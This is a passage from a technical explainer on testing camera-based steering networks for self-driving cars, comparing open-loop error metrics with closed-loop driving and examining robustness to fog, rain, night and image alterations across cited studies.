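MAE = (1/N) Σ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ|

with ŷ for the prediction and y for the human's steering angle. The mean squared error (MSE), the usual training loss, squares each difference before averaging. If four predictions are each 1° off, the MAE is 1° and the MSE is 1. If three are exact and one is 4° off, the MAE is still 1° but the MSE is 4. Neither measure depends on the order of the frames or on whether the errors point left or right.

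Cross-track error is the sideways distance between the car and the path it should follow. It is more relevant to safety than error on recorded images, but researchers can measure it only while the network is steering.

### A steering bias of one degree

Suppose a network always turns the steering wheel 1° too far to the left. The car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and has a 15:1 steering ratio and axles 2.8 m apart.

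1. The front wheels are off by 1/15 of a degree, or 0.00116 radians.
2. The car follows a curve of 0.00116 / 2.8 = 0.000416 per metre, a bend with a radius of 2.4 km.
3. The sideways acceleration is 25² × 0.000416 = 0.26 m/s².
4. After t seconds the car has moved ½ × 0.26 × t² metres sideways, which is 0.13 m after one second and 1.2 m after three.

A car 1.9 m wide in the centre of a 3.5 m lane has 0.8 m to spare on each side, so it would cross the line after about 2.5 seconds. (The calculation leaves out tyre slip, which makes most cars turn a little less sharply at this speed.)

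The table compares this network with two others whose errors are also 1° in every frame but change direction. Each error lasts a tenth of a second.

| Direction of the 1° error | MAE | MSE | Sideways drift after 1 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1° | 1 | 13 cm | 117 cm |
| Random | 1° | 1 | typically 5 cm | typically 25 cm |
| Alternating left and right | 1° | 1 | 1 cm | 4 cm |

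These figures assume that nothing corrects the drift. Normally the camera's view changes as the car moves sideways, and a good network steers back. If it turns the wheel back by 4° for each metre off-centre, the biased car settles about 25 cm from the centre, where the correction cancels the bias. A car whose network has not learned to steer back leaves the lane. Recordings of careful driving rarely reveal this difference, so the two networks could have the same open-loop error.

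### How mistakes compound

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell derived a limit in 2010 on how badly a cloned driver can do. Divide a drive into T steps, and count a step as wrong if the steering differs from the expert's by more than some tolerance. Let ε be the network's average rate of wrong steps on images from the expert's own driving. The argument is short:

1. Until its first mistake, the network receives the same images as the expert would. The chance of at least one mistake in T steps is therefore at most T · ε.
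2. After a mistake, the car may be somewhere the expert never went. The error rate ε was measured on other images and guarantees nothing here, so in the worst case every later step is wrong too, up to T steps in all.
3. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most T · ε × T = T²ε.

If the network instead recovered at once from every mistake, the limit would be Tε. With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, or ten seconds at ten steps a second, the two limits are

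100² × 0.001 = 10 wrong steps

100 × 0.001 = 0.1 wrong steps

Over 200 steps, the two totals become 40 and 0.2. The larger is a worst case, not a forecast. The first mistake comes on average about halfway through, which cuts the 10 to about 5, but the total still grows with the square of the length. Errors often build up less on real roads, and training on PilotNet's shifted images teaches a network some of the recoveries. However, a low ε alone cannot rule out the worst case.

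### DAgger

In 2011 Ross and Bagnell, with Geoffrey Gordon, proposed a way to close most of this gap. They called it DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train the network on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the network drive and record the images it encounters.
3. Ask the expert for the correct action on each of those images.
4. Add them to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat.

The training set then includes images of the places the network's own mistakes lead to. After enough rounds, the limit for the best network found is roughly u · T · ε, where ε is the error rate on the images collected along the way and u is the most extra wrong steps one mistake can cause if the expert drives from then on. In the example, the limit is again 0.1 if a mistake causes one wrong step, but it rises to 2 if recovery takes 20 steps.

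This result requires a network that can fit all the collected data with low error and an expert who can label images from drives that the expert did not control. Such labelling is hard for steering, because people judge the right angle partly by feeling how the car responds. Mistakes must also be recoverable. If one wrong turn hits a lorry, u can be as large as T, and the error bound again grows with the square of T. The method also requires letting a partly trained network drive, so it suits simulators better than public roads. comma.ai applies a similar idea by training in a world model.

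An easier approximation is to disturb the expert's steering and record the recovery. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, did this in 10% of their training data for CNNs in CARLA, a driving simulator. The share of trips completed in an unfamiliar town rose from 4% to 20% with one camera and fell from 8% to 4% with three. Each test had only 25 trips, so the fall amounts to one trip and is too small to be meaningful.

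### Causal confusion

Training can also go wrong when the network learns to predict the driver's action from something that accompanies it rather than from its cause. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine called this causal confusion in 2019. In their example, a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network whose camera view includes the light achieves very low error on recorded images by braking when the light is on. Once the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it may never start braking. Covering the light would make it a better driver, even with less information, because it would have to respond to the cause of braking, such as a pedestrian ahead.

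The car's past motion can mislead in the same way. Suppose a driver, recorded for ten seconds at ten frames a second, holds the wheel straight for five seconds, turns it steadily to 10° over the next second, and keeps it there. A program that copies the previous frame's angle is 1° off in ten frames and exact in the other 90, so its MAE is 0.1°. If the program controlled the car, it would start at 0°, keep copying its own previous angle of 0°, and miss the bend.

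De Haan and colleagues tested the effect with three Atari video games, including a car-racing game. They trained some networks to imitate an expert player from the ordinary screen, and others from a screen that also showed the player's previous action as a small number. Both versions had almost no error on held-out recordings. But the networks that saw the number needed far more recordings to play as well as the others, or never did. To fix this, they trained a network that could work with different subsets of its inputs, then chose a subset by letting the network play or by asking the expert about selected situations. These experiments establish the mechanism, but they don't measure how often it occurs in cars.

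*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Li and colleagues that a simple network given only the car's speed and acceleration, with no image, matched the best open-loop results on nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives. Low open-loop error is harder to achieve without images when the recordings are more varied. *DriveE2E* (2025) describes a test with a wider range of traffic situations, in which AD-MLP, another network that relies on the car's own motion, had the highest open-loop error of five models and also drove worst.

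### Experiments that compared the two tests

In 2018, Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 CNNs to predict the steering angle and had each one steer in the CARLA simulator, whose expert controlled the speed. They checked whether the networks with the lowest errors on recordings completed the most trips. Correlations are given here without their signs, since a higher error should go with fewer completed trips. A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

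| Recordings used for the error | Measure | Correlation with completed trips |
|---|---|---|
| Front camera | MSE | 0.39 |
| Front camera | MAE | 0.61 |
| Front camera | Wrong choice among left, straight and right | 0.65 |
| Front camera, with disturbed driving | MSE | 0.54 |
| Front and two side cameras | MSE | 0.77 |

Adding images from side cameras helped more than changing the error metric. These cameras face 30° to the left and right, so the network scores well on their images only if it corrects its direction. Summing the errors over successive frames should expose a steady bias, but it worked no better than plain MAE. This may be because the decisive errors occur in places that the recordings don't cover.

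In one comparison in the unfamiliar town, two networks had MSEs of 0.0065 and 0.0066 but completed 36% and 56% of their trips. In another case, two networks had similar errors, but one completed most of its trips while the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. One badly timed turn barely changes an average over a whole recording. The correlations exclude the half of the networks with the highest errors, so they are probably lower than they would be across all 45. An open-loop test can still rule out very poor networks.

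#### Looking only at the last three seconds

*Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2023) reports a later experiment that seems to contradict this. It repeated 2020 work by Haq and colleagues, who had found many simulated drives in which the car left its lane although the network's mean absolute error stayed below 2.5°. Haq and colleagues attributed this to accumulating errors, but Stocco and colleagues suspected that averaging hid large errors. For example, if the error is 1° for 17 seconds and 8° for the three seconds before the car leaves the lane, the average is about 2°, which is still below 2.5°.

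Researchers tested two CNNs, Autumn and Chauffeur, on a small radio-controlled car on an 11 m track and in a simulated copy of that track, and corrupted the images to make the networks fail. For each image from the three seconds before a failure, they found the most similar image in the human-driven training data and treated the human's steering in it as correct.

| Test | Failures the MAE missed (Autumn, Chauffeur) | False alarms (Autumn, Chauffeur) |
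|---|---|---|
| Simulator, whole drive | 11 and 9 of 18 | 0 and 0 of 18 |
| Simulator, last 3 seconds | 2 and 0 of 18 | 0 and 0 of 18 |
| Physical car, last 3 seconds | 2 and 2 of 18 | 4 and 5 of 18 |

The paper lists no missed failures for Chauffeur on the physical car in its text, but two in its table. The false alarms came from harmless differences in steering style. In one bend, the human steered 10° and the network about 16°, and the car stayed on the track.

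Stocco and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of test largely agree. But the images before each failure came from drives that the network itself controlled, and the researchers knew when it had failed. Large errors do appear just before a car leaves the road, but a test on recordings of human driving may never include those moments. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Codevilla and colleagues.

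#### A full-size car

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared tests on recorded images with live driving, using a Volkswagen Passat on a 450 m public street. A CNN modelled on PilotNet steered the car at 20 km/h. The team first altered recorded camera images in 41 ways, at up to five strengths, and measured how much each alteration changed the CNN's steering predictions. They then drove the car with the alterations that could run in real time applied to its live camera images.

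The open-loop MSE had a moderate rank correlation of 0.56 with the failure rate on the road. A filter that keeps only fine detail had an average MSE of 0.10, one of the lower values, but at full strength it made the car hit something after 96% of the route. Another alteration, which spreads out the brightness values, had an MSE of 0.65, yet the car finished the route, though with the jerkiest steering of any completed run. The errors appear to be in radians, so even an MSE of 0.10 corresponds to a typical change of about 18° at the steering wheel.

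The paper also reports that the five alterations ranked worst on recordings had no overlap with the five worst on the road. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the team seems to have driven most combinations of alteration and strength only once, so each has a failure rate of 0% or 100%. More than 30 failed, so which five rank worst is largely arbitrary. The MSE here measures the change from the network's own normal output, not the distance from a human's steering. The correlation is more informative, but it comes from one network, driven on one street where that network had also been trained.

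### When open-loop scores do predict driving

Newer open-loop tests ask whether a planned path would be safe instead of how far it lies from the human's. NAVSIM checks a four-second plan against recorded traffic. Its score is

score = NC × DAC × (5 · TTC + 2 · C + 5 · EP) / 12

NC stands for avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for keeping enough time before a possible collision, C for comfort and EP for progress along the route. A plan with full marks except for a progress score of 0.8 scores 0.92 overall. If the plan leaves the road, DAC is 0, which makes the overall score 0. A plan that passes a broken-down van on the left can score well even if the human passed it on the right, whereas MSE would penalise the difference.

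Wang and colleagues collected published results for systems that had taken both this test and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test on 220 short routes in CARLA. Across eight systems, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.90. Across seven systems scored on the older measure, the distance between planned and recorded positions, they found no significant relationship with Bench2Drive scores. They report a correlation of −0.36, but the values in their table yield about −0.14.

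The 0.90 correlation needs some caution because it comes from only eight systems, and newer systems tend to be better at everything, which raises the correlation between any two tests. The two tests also ranked some systems differently. SafeDrive came third in NAVSIM, with the best collision score, but fifth in Bench2Drive, where it lost points because its cautious driving was slow. All eight are whole driving systems that also control speed, so the correlation does not apply to the steering error of a small CNN.

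Open-loop loss, the error on recorded data, can be a more reliable guide to driving performance within one model design than across designs. Wang and colleagues report that researchers at Waymo found a regular relationship between this loss and closed-loop failures, which occur when the model controls the car, as they scaled up one family of models. The relationship did not hold across families. Even within one design, the choice of measure matters. *iPad* (2025) describes a test of two versions of a driving model, each saved at 20 stages of training. As driving performance improved, the overall and progress scores rose but the collision scores fell. A likely reason is that recorded cars cannot react. If the model pulls out slightly earlier than the human did, a recorded car drives into it, though a real driver would have braked.

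Open-loop scores also seem better at identifying bad systems than at choosing among good ones. In *DriveE2E*, the same model did worst in open-loop and closed-loop tests, but VAD had the lowest error on recordings, at 0.89 m, while UniAD completed the most routes, at 47%. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore treats open-loop results as supporting evidence only. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends combining at least one test on real recordings with one closed-loop test in which other road users react.

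### From the simulator to the road

Most closed-loop results come from simulators, which have their own errors. In NVIDIA's simulator, networks once scored better by using its image distortions as steering cues. Results also depend on the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues note that the Hydra-NeXt system scores 65.89 or 73.86 on the same Bench2Drive routes, depending on how slow driving is scored.

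Stocco and colleagues measured part of the gap between real and simulated images by translating 31 real sequences from their small car into the simulator's visual style and running networks trained on real images on both versions. The difference in MAE between versions stayed below their threshold of 2.5° in 90% of sequences for Chauffeur but in only 39% for Autumn. The same simulated images can therefore be a fair substitute for real ones when testing one CNN and a poor substitute when testing another. They also cite an earlier comparison of virtual and physical driving tests in which about 60% of results transferred. *Mind the Gap!* (2021), a study of whether such results transfer, argues that nobody can trace in advance how small individual prediction errors lead to a failure, which is a reason to test the whole car.

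The image alterations used on the Passat allow another rough comparison, between simulated and real driving. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) tested 32 kinds of alteration in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*. Their tests included closed-loop driving in simulators, and they reported that all 32 kinds exposed failures. On the real street, 21 kinds caused no failures even at full strength. The networks, roads and speeds differed, so this doesn't prove that simulators are too harsh. Some of the same alterations might have caused a crash on a faster road, where there is less time to recover.

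## Steering predictions in changed light, weather and surroundings

A steering network that works well in dry daylight may steer a car off the road at night, in fog or in a town unlike those in its training data. Some of these conditions hide the road from the camera, while others leave it visible but make it look different from the roads in the training images.

### How each condition changes the image

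Fog weakens the contrast of everything in the image, and distant things most. If C₀ is the contrast in clear air, d the distance and β the density of the fog, the camera receives a contrast of

C(d) = C₀ · e^(−βd)

Visibility is usually defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, so a visibility of 100 m gives an attenuation coefficient β of 0.03 per metre. A lane marking that is 60 grey levels brighter than the tarmac in clear air is then 44 levels brighter at 10 m, 24 at 30 m and 10 at 60 m. The network can still follow the marking beside the car but may detect a bend too late.

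Less of the road ahead is also visible at night, because headlights light the near road much more strongly than the far road. Lane markings often contain glass beads that reflect this light back towards the car, so they may stand out better than a kerb or a grass verge. Street lamps and oncoming headlights add bright spots that daytime images lack.

Low sun can saturate part of the image and erase the edges there. It also causes streaks of flare, and its reflection on a wet road can be as bright as a lane marking.

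Shadows leave the road visible but add misleading edges. If sunlit tarmac has a grey value of 120 and sunlit paint 200, shade that cuts the light to a third lowers these values to 40 and 67. The simple edge filter [−1, 0, 1] then gives 27 for a lane marking in the shade but 80 for the border between shaded and sunlit tarmac. A network therefore has to learn to tell lane markings from shadows by the shape and position of their edges.

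In rain, streaks in the air add fine lines to the image, drops on the windscreen blur patches of the road, and water on the tarmac reflects the sky and weakens the contrast of the markings. Mud on the windscreen or dirt on the lens covers the same part of every image, so it may hide one side of the lane for the whole journey.

When road markings fade, a network loses one strong cue, but if it has trained on unmarked roads it can use others. On one such road, PilotNet used the border between grass and tarmac. On an unfamiliar road, every cue may be visible, but the kerbs, parked cars and junctions appear in new arrangements. People can also deliberately mislead a network with small changes to an image or a roadside object, which is a separate security problem.

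### Finding errors without a correct answer

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) was an early attempt to find such failures automatically. It tested three steering networks, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which had placed second, third and sixth in a competition held by the online school Udacity. The researchers altered recorded road images in nine ways. They changed the brightness by adding a constant to every pixel, and the contrast by multiplying every pixel by a constant. They shifted, scaled, sheared and rotated the images to imitate other camera positions. They also blurred the images and used Photoshop filters to add rain and fog.

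Nobody had driven through the altered scenes, so no recorded steering existed for them. The team reused the human's steering from the original image, on the assumption that a driver would steer the same way in rain as in dry weather. Their program flagged an error if

(y − ŷ)² > λ · MSE

where y is the human's steering on the original image, ŷ the network's prediction on the altered one, and MSE the network's mean squared error on unaltered images. The factor λ sets the tolerance. The team scaled the steering so that 1 meant 25°. With λ = 5 and a published MSE of 0.06, the program would flag errors above √0.3 × 25, or about 14°.

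At that tolerance it flagged 6,339 errors:

| Alteration | Rambo | Chauffeur | Epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 4,112 | 201 | 135 |
| Rain | 27 | 650 | 64 |
| One simple alteration, such as blur or brightness | 49 | 152 | 129 |
| Several alterations combined | 666 | 89 | 65 |

Almost two-thirds of the errors came from one network in fog, while another network made more errors in rain. The error counts also depend heavily on the tolerance, λ. Raising λ from 1 to 10 reduces the count for rain from 6,133 to 63.

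A flagged error does not necessarily mean the car would crash. Some alterations change the correct steering angle, so the human's original steering no longer applies. After a sideways shift, for example, the car should steer back, as in PilotNet's training images. To limit this problem, Tian and colleagues left out any simple alteration that changed a network's average squared error by more than 0.03 in either direction. This removes unfair tests, but it would also remove a fair test that the network failed on most images. The team then checked the flagged images by eye and judged 130 of the predictions to be safe.

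An error on a single image is also weak evidence of how the car would drive. No steering motor can turn the front wheels 14° in a twentieth of a second, so one wrong prediction between correct ones barely changes the car's path. Real fog lasts much longer than one frame, and a run of errors in the same direction could take the car off the road. The test could not distinguish these two cases because the networks never drove a car.

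### Letting the network drive through altered images

The 2025 benchmark by Lambertenghi and colleagues tested in simulation how image alterations affect driving. They collected 38 kinds of alteration from the research literature, then dropped those that made the road unrecognisable or took too long to compute. They trained DAVE-2 (PilotNet) to control steering and throttle in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. In each simulator, the network drove ten roads at five strengths of each remaining alteration, for a total of 50 runs per alteration. A run failed if the car left its lane or took more than 200 seconds. With unaltered images, the network completed every road.

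| Alteration | Runs completed in Udacity | Runs completed in Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted image | 20% | 64% |
| Swapped or inverted colours | 24% | 82% |
| Snow | 30% | 96% |
| Fog | 54% | 90% |
| Black patches, similar to dirt on the lens | 58% | 66% |
| Frosted glass | 70% | 94% |
| Motion blur | 84% | 94% |
| Higher contrast | 90% | 52% |
| Changed brightness | 92% | 96% |

Snow was one of the most harmful alterations in one simulator and almost harmless in the other, while contrast showed the opposite pattern. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that this is because the simulators model the car's motion differently. The training images also differed, so the two networks had probably learned different cues. A ranking of weather conditions from one simulator may therefore not hold in another. Changing the brightness did little harm in either simulator, which is expected because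 it mostly preserves edges. Real low sun changes brightness less evenly and saturates only part of the image.

In the 2026 tests on a real street, Lambertenghi and colleagues applied similar alterations to the live camera images of a Volkswagen Passat. They began with the highest of five strengths and reduced it until the car finished the route.

| Simulated condition | Strengths at which the car failed |
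|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 2 to 5 |
| Frost | 2 to 5 |
| Sun glare | 3 to 5 |
| Splatter | 4 and 5 |
| Darkness | 5 only |
| Smoke | 5 only |
| Raindrops, brightening, changed contrast | None |

Strong snowflakes or splatter made the steering swing so violently that the run could not properly begin. With glare, the car drove about half the route and then turned too little in a bend. Simulated fog and falling rain were not tested on the road because they took too long to compute. Fog took an average of 288 milliseconds per image, while the camera delivered a new image every 33 milliseconds.

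The team also tested the same CNN in real conditions, with three runs in each. It completed all three in normal weather and one of three on a wet road. It completed none with mud on the windscreen, with raindrops, or with the sun shining into the camera. Two of the three runs with sun in the camera ended after 13% and 14% of the route. The CNN failed in real raindrops even though simulated drops had caused no failures at full strength. The real tests used a longer route with one more bend, which may account for part of the difference, but passing a synthetic test is weak evidence that a network can handle the real condition.

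### Whether steering error predicts leaving the road

Steering error on recorded images only moderately predicted failure on the Passat, with a rank correlation of 0.56. Using the largest single change in steering instead of the average did not improve the correlation, which was 0.55.

The connection is loose partly because the same error matters more in some places than in others. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that the camera failures clustered in five places along the route, three of them in its middle section. There the car turned too much, turned too little, or drifted towards parked cars after a bend. An average over the recording gives errors in these few seconds the same weight as errors on a straight stretch, where the car has time to recover.

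Steering error is useful for finding conditions that should be tested by driving, but a low error does not show that the network can drive safely in those conditions. The recordings also need to include each condition on difficult stretches of road, because a network can appear to handle rain if all the rain was recorded on straight roads.

### CNNs and transformers in unfamiliar conditions

Except for DeepTest's combined alterations, the tests so far changed one thing at a time and mainly used CNNs. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) used VISTA, a simulator that builds new camera views from recordings of real drives, to vary five factors separately: the scene (countryside or town), the season, the weather, the time of day, and whether cars or animals were on the road.

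Their main networks learned from 14 recorded drives in the countryside on dry summer days with other cars on the road. The networks were then tested in conditions that differed from the training data in one, two or three factors, with 100 runs in each new set of conditions. Each run lasted at most 200 steps at 30 steps per second, or just under seven seconds. A run succeeded if the car finished it without failures such as colliding or leaving the lane.

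Some of the networks received features from DINO, CLIP or BLIP-2, large image models pre-trained on huge collections of pictures. Mallak and Maalouf kept these models fixed and trained only a small transformer that used their features to drive.

| Network | Familiar conditions | One change | Two changes | Three changes | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 100% | 41% | 41% | 39% | about 7 ms |
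| Transformer | 100% | 63% | 56% | 49% | 17 ms |
| Transformer with 16 frames | 61% | 61% | 46% | 37% | 17 ms |
| Transformer on DINO features | – | 86% | 82% | 85% | about 40 ms |
| Transformer on CLIP features | – | 87% | 85% | 89% | about 67 ms |
| Transformer on BLIP-2 features | 100% | 89% | 88% | 90% | 2,355 ms |

Across all the changed conditions, the plain transformer succeeded in 57.2% of runs and the CNN of similar size in 40.4%. This is good evidence that the transformer is more reliable in this setting, though it took about 2.4 times as long to process an image. It may have succeeded more often because it can directly compare distant parts of the image, such as the two sides of the road, but the experiment did not test this.

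Pre-training made a bigger difference than the choice between a CNN and a transformer. It raised the average to between 84.0% and 88.5%, 27 to 31 points above the plain transformer. The experiment included no CNN with comparable pre-training, so it can't show how much of this gain depends on using transformers. The main cause of the gain may well be that the pre-training images cover far more kinds of light and scenery than 14 country drives.

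Transformers can also fail badly in poor weather. The 2025 benchmark by Lambertenghi and colleagues tested SegFormer, a transformer that labels every pixel as road, vehicle, building and so on. Its score for the overlap between predicted and true areas, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.66 in normal weather to 0.37 in simulated fog and 0.39 in rain.

The most robust network in the VISTA tests, the BLIP-2 version, was too slow to use in a car. At 100 km/h, a car travels 65 metres while this network processes one image, compared with about 1.1 metres for the DINO version. The success rates are also high partly because the runs were short. If failures occur at a constant rate, success in 88.5% of runs of under seven seconds means roughly one failure a minute, and the plain CNN would fail about every seven seconds.

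Using 16 frames instead of one did not help. Mallak and Maalouf describe the multi-frame networks as more resilient to the first change, because their success rate hardly fell. But the multi-frame transformer succeeded in only 61% of runs under familiar conditions, so its success rate had less room to fall.

### Which changes hurt most

In VISTA, moving from countryside to town lowered the success rate by about 31% on average, as did moving from day to night. Replacing cars with animals lowered it by 10%, and moderate rain by 7%. Moving from summer to autumn lowered it by 10%, and from summer to spring by 15%.

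Some of the other averages are much larger, such as 85% for autumn to spring and 67% for night to day. The averages seem to combine networks with different designs and training data. Mallak and Maalouf trained a network on a single autumn drive, so the autumn figure may reflect one poorly trained network. The ranking of town and night above moderate rain is more plausible, but it doesn't always hold, since drops on the glass were enough to end every run on the Passat.

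The results suggest testing first at night, in unfamiliar towns, in direct sun and with something on the glass in front of the camera. Fog should also be tested, though the evidence on it comes only from recordings and simulators.

### Several changes at once

Mallak and Maalouf also conclude that the effects of several changes do not simply add up. The fairest way to check this is to follow one network through single and combined changes, as the table does for the BLIP-2 version, which succeeded in all its runs under familiar conditions. The last column adds up the losses from the single changes.

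| Change from a country road by day with cars | Success | Loss in points | Sum of the single losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 97.3% | 2.7 | – |
| Night | 92.1% | 7.9 | – |
| Town | 60.6% | 39.4 | – |
| Night and animals | 86.2% | 13.8 | 10.6 |
| Town and animals | 63.6% | 36.4 | 42.1 |
| Town and night | 84.8% | 15.2 | 47.3 |
| Town, night and animals | 86.0% | 14.0 | 50.0 |

Night and animals were the only combination that did more harm than the sum of their separate effects, and with 100 runs the difference of about three points could be chance. The town was easier at night than by day. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may bring back useful edges. The night recordings may instead have come from easier streets, because VISTA relies on real drives and changing the time of day can also change the road.

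They also report combinations that look much worse than their parts, such as an 81% loss when spring changes to summer and day to night together. That average may come from different networks than the single-change averages, so it is weak evidence that combining the changes does extra harm. Further changes can also add little loss. The CNN lost 59 points with the first change and only about two more by the third, partly because a network that already fails most of its runs can't do much worse.

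Neither the sum of the individual losses nor the largest one reliably predicted the loss from combined changes, so testing each condition separately is not enough. The results also don't support a general rule that combined changes do more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

### Training on altered images

Training on altered images is one remedy that adds no computation in the car. Tian and colleagues retrained Epoch, a single CNN, with two-thirds of their synthetic rain and fog images and tested it on the rest. Its MSE fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog, from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain, and from 0.10 to 0.09 on unaltered images. But the split was random and all the images came from one recording, so many test images were probably nearly identical to training images, and the gain on a new road could be much smaller.

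In the 2025 benchmark, Lambertenghi and colleagues let DAVE-2 drive two additional simulated roads with altered images while a separate controller, which knew the course of the road, computed the correct command for each image. They then trained the network for one more pass on these images and commands, much like a single round of DAgger. They tested it in the simulator's own weather, which the retraining had not used. The published success rates fit 14 test roads, although the description of the experiment mentions 15.

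| Simulated condition | Roads completed before | Roads completed after |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| Dawn | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Moonlight | 3 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| Starlight | 3 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| Dark and overcast | 7 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Rain | 6 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| Snow | 5 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| Fog | 2 of 14 | 8 of 14 |

(For the dark, overcast scene before retraining, the paper gives a success rate of 5%, but the seven failures it lists imply 50%.)

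After retraining, the network completed 73 of 98 runs across the seven changed conditions, up from 34. It also improved in normal weather, so some of this gain may have come from the two additional roads rather than the altered images. A comparison network retrained on the same roads without altered images would have shown whether it did.

However, the retrained network drove less steadily than the original. In normal conditions, a measure of how quickly the car moved sideways within its lane rose from 2.3% to 5.2%. The comparison includes only completed roads, so the retrained network's figure also covers roads that the original network could not finish. That could explain some of the increase, but probably not all of it.

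The same kind of remedy worked even better on the Passat. Lambertenghi and colleagues added one altered copy of every training image, choosing the alteration and its strength at random. The retrained CNN completed all 12 runs in mud, raindrops and sun and on the wet road, compared with one before retraining. In normal weather, it also had 14% less cross-track error and 31% less steering jitter.

This is strong evidence that crude alterations can help against real disturbances, but it comes from a single street, where the team both trained and tested the network, with only three runs in each condition. The retrained network also had more training than the original, which may explain the improvement in normal weather. The simulator result suggests that smoother driving is not guaranteed elsewhere.

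### More varied recordings

Recording real drives in more conditions avoids the artificial look of altered images but costs more. In VISTA, increasing summer drives from five to 14 raised the plain transformer's average success in changed conditions from 52.4% to 57.2%. Mallak and Maalouf report a larger gain of 11.8 points, but that compares five spring drives with 14 summer ones.

They also trained the transformer on winter drives in snow. Averaged over all the changed conditions, this version scored 50.9%, slightly below the 52.4% of the version trained on five summer drives. After one change, the winter version succeeded in 98% of runs, compared with 65% for the summer version. This does not necessarily show that training in hard conditions prepares a network for easier ones, because one change from a snowy country road may mean little more than animals instead of cars, while one change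 from a summer road can mean night or a town.

Adding drives from the missing conditions is more promising. When Mallak and Maalouf added summer nights to the BLIP-2 version's training data, its success in towns by day rose from 60.6% to 70.1%. When they also added town drives by day, its success in towns with rain reached 93.1%, compared with 80.7% for the version trained only in the countryside by day.

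Training on more kinds of recording lowered success in the original conditions from 100% to 98.3% with two kinds and 98.9% with three. On snowy country roads, success fell from 99.1% to 94.1% with three kinds. These losses are small compared with the gains in towns, but they might matter more to a manufacturer whose cars mostly drive in one environment.

### Removing rain from the image

Seferian and Yang (2024), in *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety in Rain*, tried to remove rain from images before they reached the steering network. They recorded identical drives in the CARLA simulator in clear weather and in rain. They then trained a network on 16,000 pairs of images to turn the rainy image in each pair into the clear one. CARLA's rain looked unrealistic, so they redrew it with thinner, paler streaks.

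To measure the effect, they ran PilotNet on images from a multi-lane road with straight sections and gentle bends. Its predictions were not used to steer the car.

| Images | Mean steering error |
|---|---|
| Clear weather | 0.36° |
| Light rain | 0.56° |
| Heavy rain | 1.20° |
| Rain removed | 0.51° |

If the last row refers to heavy rain, which seems likely, the cleaning removed 82% of the error that the rain had added.

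Heavy rain is more dangerous than the average error suggests. In three bends, PilotNet continued almost straight ahead and its error reached about 10°. In the earlier example of a car at 90 km/h, a constant error of that size would take the car over the line after 0.8 seconds. Light rain had a milder effect. PilotNet turned in the right direction, but not far enough.

Seferian and Yang recorded all the clear images at noon in sunshine, so their cleaning network also learned to turn grey scenes into sunny ones. This change in lighting may have helped PilotNet as much as removing the streaks did. The cleaned images lost some detail in leaves, and parts of tall buildings were missing or distorted. Lane markings could be lost or distorted in the same way. If rain hides a marking completely, the network can only draw a likely one, just as the network that erased drivers' glasses had to fill in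 what they hid. The cleaning network was not designed to handle drops on the windscreen or spray from other vehicles.

Seferian and Yang published neither the processing time of their cleaning step nor a test on images that were already clear, so its effect in normal conditions is unknown. Running it all the time would add a delay and might erase real detail on a dry day. A car could run it only in rain, but it would first need a reliable way to detect poor visibility. For a known condition such as rain, training the steering network on rainy images looks like the better first choice.

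### Adding other sensors

When the camera image lacks the necessary information, another sensor may still supply it. LiDAR measures distances with its own laser pulses, so it works in the dark and does not mistake the edge of a shadow for a kerb. It has trouble with fog, though. In the simple fog model that Lambertenghi and colleagues used, a measured point at distance d survives with probability

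P(d) = e^(−αd)

where α sets the strength of the fog. This is the same exponential loss that affects the camera's contrast.

A separate system drove the Passat, using LiDAR to find obstacles and planning a path around them on a detailed map. Fog and rain simulated with simple models made it fail even at the lowest of three strengths. The simple models removed more obstacles from the data than detailed physical models did, so they may exaggerate the effect of real weather. The detailed models were too slow to run in the car.

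Small losses of data could also be dangerous. With one kind of random noise, more than 96% of the obstacles in recordings were still detectable, but the car failed at every noise strength. During the drives, obstacles briefly disappeared and reappeared, which probably disrupted the path planning.

The camera and LiDAR systems drove separately, so the experiment does not measure how much safer a car with both would be. Extra sensors add expense and use computing power in all weather, and the car needs a rule for when they disagree. Suppose a camera misses 1% of obstacles and a radar misses 2%, independently of each other. A car that brakes when either detects an obstacle misses only 0.02%, but it also brakes for every false alarm from either one. A car that brakes only when both detect an obstacle has fewer false alarms but misses about 3%, more than either sensor alone. Ford's emergency braking,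 which did not act in either BlueCruise crash, also relied on the camera and radar agreeing.

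## Detecting that a steering network should not be trusted

A steering CNN such as PilotNet returns a steering command for any image, including one of dense fog or a muddy windscreen. Its last layer multiplies ten feature values by ten weights, adds a bias and outputs the sum, and no value of that sum means "unknown". With a cap over the lens, PilotNet might output a curvature of 0.001, which the controller could not distinguish from a well-founded 0.001 on a clear day.

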